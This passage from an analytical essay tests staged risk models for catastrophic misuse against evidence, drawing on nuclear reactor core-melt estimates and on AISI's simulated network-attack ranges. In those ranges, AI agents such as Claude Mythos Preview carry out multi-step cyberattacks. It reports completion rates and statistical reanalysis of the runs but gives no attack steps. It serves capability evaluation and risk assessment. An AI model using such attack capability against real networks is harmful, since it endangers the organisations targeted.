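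The reply sets a more sensible standard, but meeting it still requires evidence. Oreskes and colleagues criticised a plan for the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain under which a model counted as adequate if it could show compliance with regulations. This left open whether the regulations were adequate. The claim that a model improves decisions is also empirical, and testing it properly would mean comparing decisions made with and without the model. For catastrophic misuse, the outcomes needed to settle that comparison are missing. An analyst can more easily check whether a particular decision would still hold given the model's known errors, but that is a much weaker test.

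### Fifty years of reactor estimates

Nuclear power offers the longest test of a staged risk model against events. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study examined two American plants in detail and extended the results to about 100. It estimated the chance of a core melt at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the fault-tree and event-tree methods were sound and that the regulator should use them more. It couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but judged that the study had greatly understated their margins of error. Among other faults, it found that the study dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once.

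In January 1979 the commission said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Two months later, pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the core melted. The study had ranked minor failures of this kind highest, whereas safety planners had concentrated on a large pipe break.

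The accident was weaker evidence about the total melt frequency. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then, so at a rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt was about 2.5%. A single event that unlikely is reason to suspect the estimate, but it doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

The worldwide record is larger, at roughly 20,000 reactor-years of power reactor operation to date. The study's rate implies one core melt over that period, but five reactors have had severe melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

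| How to count | Observed | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if one is expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| By reactor | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| By accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |

The first row would normally be enough to reject the estimate, and the second would not. The second row is the fairer test because the calculation treats core melts as independent, and the three at Fukushima clearly weren't. Neither row is a perfect test, because Chernobyl was a Soviet design unlike anything in the study, and many operators changed their plants and training after Three Mile Island. The estimate could also have been about right for the two plants the analysts examined and still be wrong for the world's reactors.

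So the study probably identified important weaknesses better than it estimated absolute risk, but there is little evidence for this. Suppose its ranking gave small failures 70% of the meltdown risk and a rival ranking gave them 20% (both figures are invented). One accident caused by a small failure would favour the study's ranking by a factor of only 3.5. Fukushima is evidence against the ranking, because a single tsunami cut the power to several reactors, a common-cause failure of the kind the Lewis group had worried about. The study had analysed reactors one at a time, so its ranking was of little help with a cause that struck several together, though it was useful for the causes it had modelled well.

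### Testing a chain on a simulated network

Cyber offence can be tested more directly because evaluators can run a whole attack many times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack mentioned earlier, in three of ten runs, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs the test. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of the same model completed it in six out of ten.

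If a run consists of 32 independent, equally hard steps and ends at the first failure, the success rate per step is the completion rate raised to the power 1/32.

| Version | Completed | 95% interval | Implied success per step | 95% interval per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 96.3% | 91.9% to 98.7% |
| May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 98.4% | 95.9% to 99.6% |

The per-step figures look precise only because taking a 32nd root pushes every value towards 100%. For the whole attack, the top of the April interval is nearly ten times the bottom. The difference between the two versions could also be chance, since equally capable versions would produce results at least this far apart about 37% of the time. There is a smaller discrepancy for GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that it completed two of ten runs, while AISI's May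 post reports three of ten.

AISI also reports that the April version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. If every step had a 96.3% chance of success, the expected average would be 18.3. With ten runs, the standard error is about 3.7, so the result is compatible with equal success rates across steps. The seven unfinished runs must have averaged nearly 18 steps, compared with an expected 12 or so. That gap is larger, but seven runs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

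A different chain fits the same results at least as well. Suppose 31 of the steps always succeed and the 19th succeeds 30% of the time. Three runs in ten would finish, the others would stop after 18 steps, and the average would be about 22. Making the 19th step certain would raise the completion rate from 30% to 100% in this chain, but only to about 31% if all 32 steps were equally hard. Oreskes and colleagues describe this problem of non-unique models. It is easy to solve here, because a list of where each run stopped would distinguish a single obstacle from 32 small ones.

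"Per-stage reliability" again depends on the choice of stage boundaries, even on one fixed test. The 32 steps form nine milestones (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*), and the completion rates for the two versions imply success rates of 87% and 94% per milestone.

The range also doesn't measure a fixed property of the AI system, because success depends on how much text the system may process. Runs on the range had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. AISI found that the April version was still improving at that limit, so some runs may have ended because the budget ran out, not because a step was too hard. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they examined were still improving near the limit. The newer Mythos checkpoint had levelled off at a high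 but incomplete average, which would be consistent with an obstacle that more computing doesn't overcome. A stage probability taken from this range should therefore be reported with the token budget.

### What would count as a test of the multiplication

To test a chain model, evaluators have to measure the stages separately, multiply the results, and only then look at the end-to-end runs. If they instead count successes at each stage in the same end-to-end runs, the product will always match the completion rate. For example, if eight of ten runs reach the midpoint and three of those eight finish, then 8/10 × 3/8 is 3/10, whatever happened inside the network.

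Multiplying success rates from poorly matched tests can give a badly wrong prediction. The April version of Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks among AISI's shorter challenges, which test one skill at a time. An analyst who used 73% for each of the nine milestones would predict a completion rate of 6%, and one who used it for each of the 32 steps would predict about four completions in 100,000 runs. The observed rate was 30%. The mismatch shows how much the result depends on matching each proxy to the right part of the chain. It doesn't rule out multiplying stage probabilities, since many of the steps may be easier than an expert-level challenge.

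Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimate is 0.60 from the range and 0.084 from multiplying stage probabilities, but this sevenfold gap isn't a proper test either. The first figure describes an AI agent on an undefended network, while most of the stage probabilities behind the second come from a model of ransomware attacks on real companies. Multiplying them also ignores correlation between stages. Either difference could account for the gap.

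End-to-end totals can also suggest the wrong bottleneck. The April version never completed Cooling Tower, a second AISI range that focuses on industrial control technology. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems. The May version completed this range in three of ten attempts.

Neither range tests a whole attack, because the AI system starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders and pays no penalty for setting off alarms. In a chain model, that means setting the probabilities of getting in and avoiding detection to 1. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that relevant tests probably need human defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. The missing stages would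 then have a different probability for each kind of defender, which no single trial could measure.

### Checks inside the model

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on proposed checks on the model itself for cases where no trial is possible. One is the stability check described earlier, in which different people supply the inputs, and participants suggested using Shapley values for it. Another is to vary an input widely and see how much the output changes. If it barely changes, an error in that input matters less.

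The second check works poorly in a chain, where an input appears to have little effect only if its range is narrow, and that range may be too narrow. The check is more useful in a model with several routes or types of attack, because some inputs there really do have little effect.

The workshop also favoured keeping several models with different structures over searching for a single best one. Agreement between their results should raise confidence, and disagreement shows the analyst which structural assumption matters. In the earlier example of the two building routes, a model with fixed attacker choices predicted that a defence would cut success at that stage by 60%, while one in which attackers switch freely predicted 20%. The analyst needs both models to see that the next thing to study is how readily attackers switch.

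Jackson and colleagues argue that models may disagree about annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, and that this agreement may matter more for a decision than the exact total. This is reasonable for choosing which safeguard to fund first, but a shared ranking doesn't help an official decide whether any of them is worth the money or whether the risk has crossed a threshold. For thresholds, Jackson and colleagues suggest conservative, upper-bound estimates, which a set of selected scenarios can't easily provide because it covers only part of the risk.

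In weather forecasting, Bayesian model averaging combines several models and gives more weight to those with more predictive skill. Forecasters can judge that skill by comparing predictions with each day's weather. A misuse analyst has no outcomes from which to calculate the weights, so the weights would be one more set of judgments.

### Agreement and shared errors

Averaging models improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ. If m models have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then:

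**Error variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)**

If ten models each have error variance σ² and their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the variance to 0.1σ². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.82σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.8σ². The models would then agree closely with one another but might all be far from the truth.

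An omitted stage produces this kind of agreement. Suppose the example chain has a sixth stage, with a median probability of 0.1 and a range spanning a factor of 100. Every model that leaves it out will overstate the chance of success about tenfold. Each will also rank delivery first, with about 80% of the log variance, however many experts supply the inputs. In the full chain, the missing stage would account for 62% of that variance and delivery for 30%. The ranking passes the stability check because nobody varied the set of stages, which is where the error lies.

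Shared sources have the same effect. If one research group borrows its stage probabilities from another, as happened with the SaferAI ransomware model, their estimates agree partly because they contain the same numbers. The simulated experts who all started from a misleading briefing figure were also very consistent. Jackson and colleagues also worry that language models used as estimators are closely related to the systems under assessment, so a blind spot about what AI can do could affect both the threat and the estimate of it.

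An analyst can check what the models share, including the list of stages, data, experts and briefing documents, before counting their agreement as evidence. A new model built by people who haven't seen the existing stage list would provide better evidence than several variations on that list. Red teaming could also expose omissions.

### Validating a part, and keeping it valid

Partial validation tests one component of a model when the whole model can't be tested. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results of randomised trials with the risk model's estimates before adding those results to the model. The comparison has to come first because a result can't test a model that already includes it. The laboratory trial of novices partly met this condition because forecasters had committed to predictions beforehand. Their predictions for the group with AI were far too high.

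Validated inputs also go out of date. AISI's two Mythos results came about a month apart, and AISI warns that a later version of the same model can change the results without any new release. The workshop therefore recommended recording every assumption, its supporting evidence and the analysts' confidence in it. Participants disagreed on how often to update a model. Most thought that changes in the evidence, such as a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or the collapse of a central assumption, should prompt a review, and that a fixed schedule alone would not be enough.

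Uplift may become harder to validate over time because it is a comparison with attackers who have no AI. As criminals adopt AI in ways that leave no trace, records of unaided attacks will become scarce. Jackson and colleagues expect that analysts may then be able to estimate uplift only through trials with recruited participants. For stages where such trials would be unethical, evidence about unaided attacks has to come from existing records or ones collected soon.
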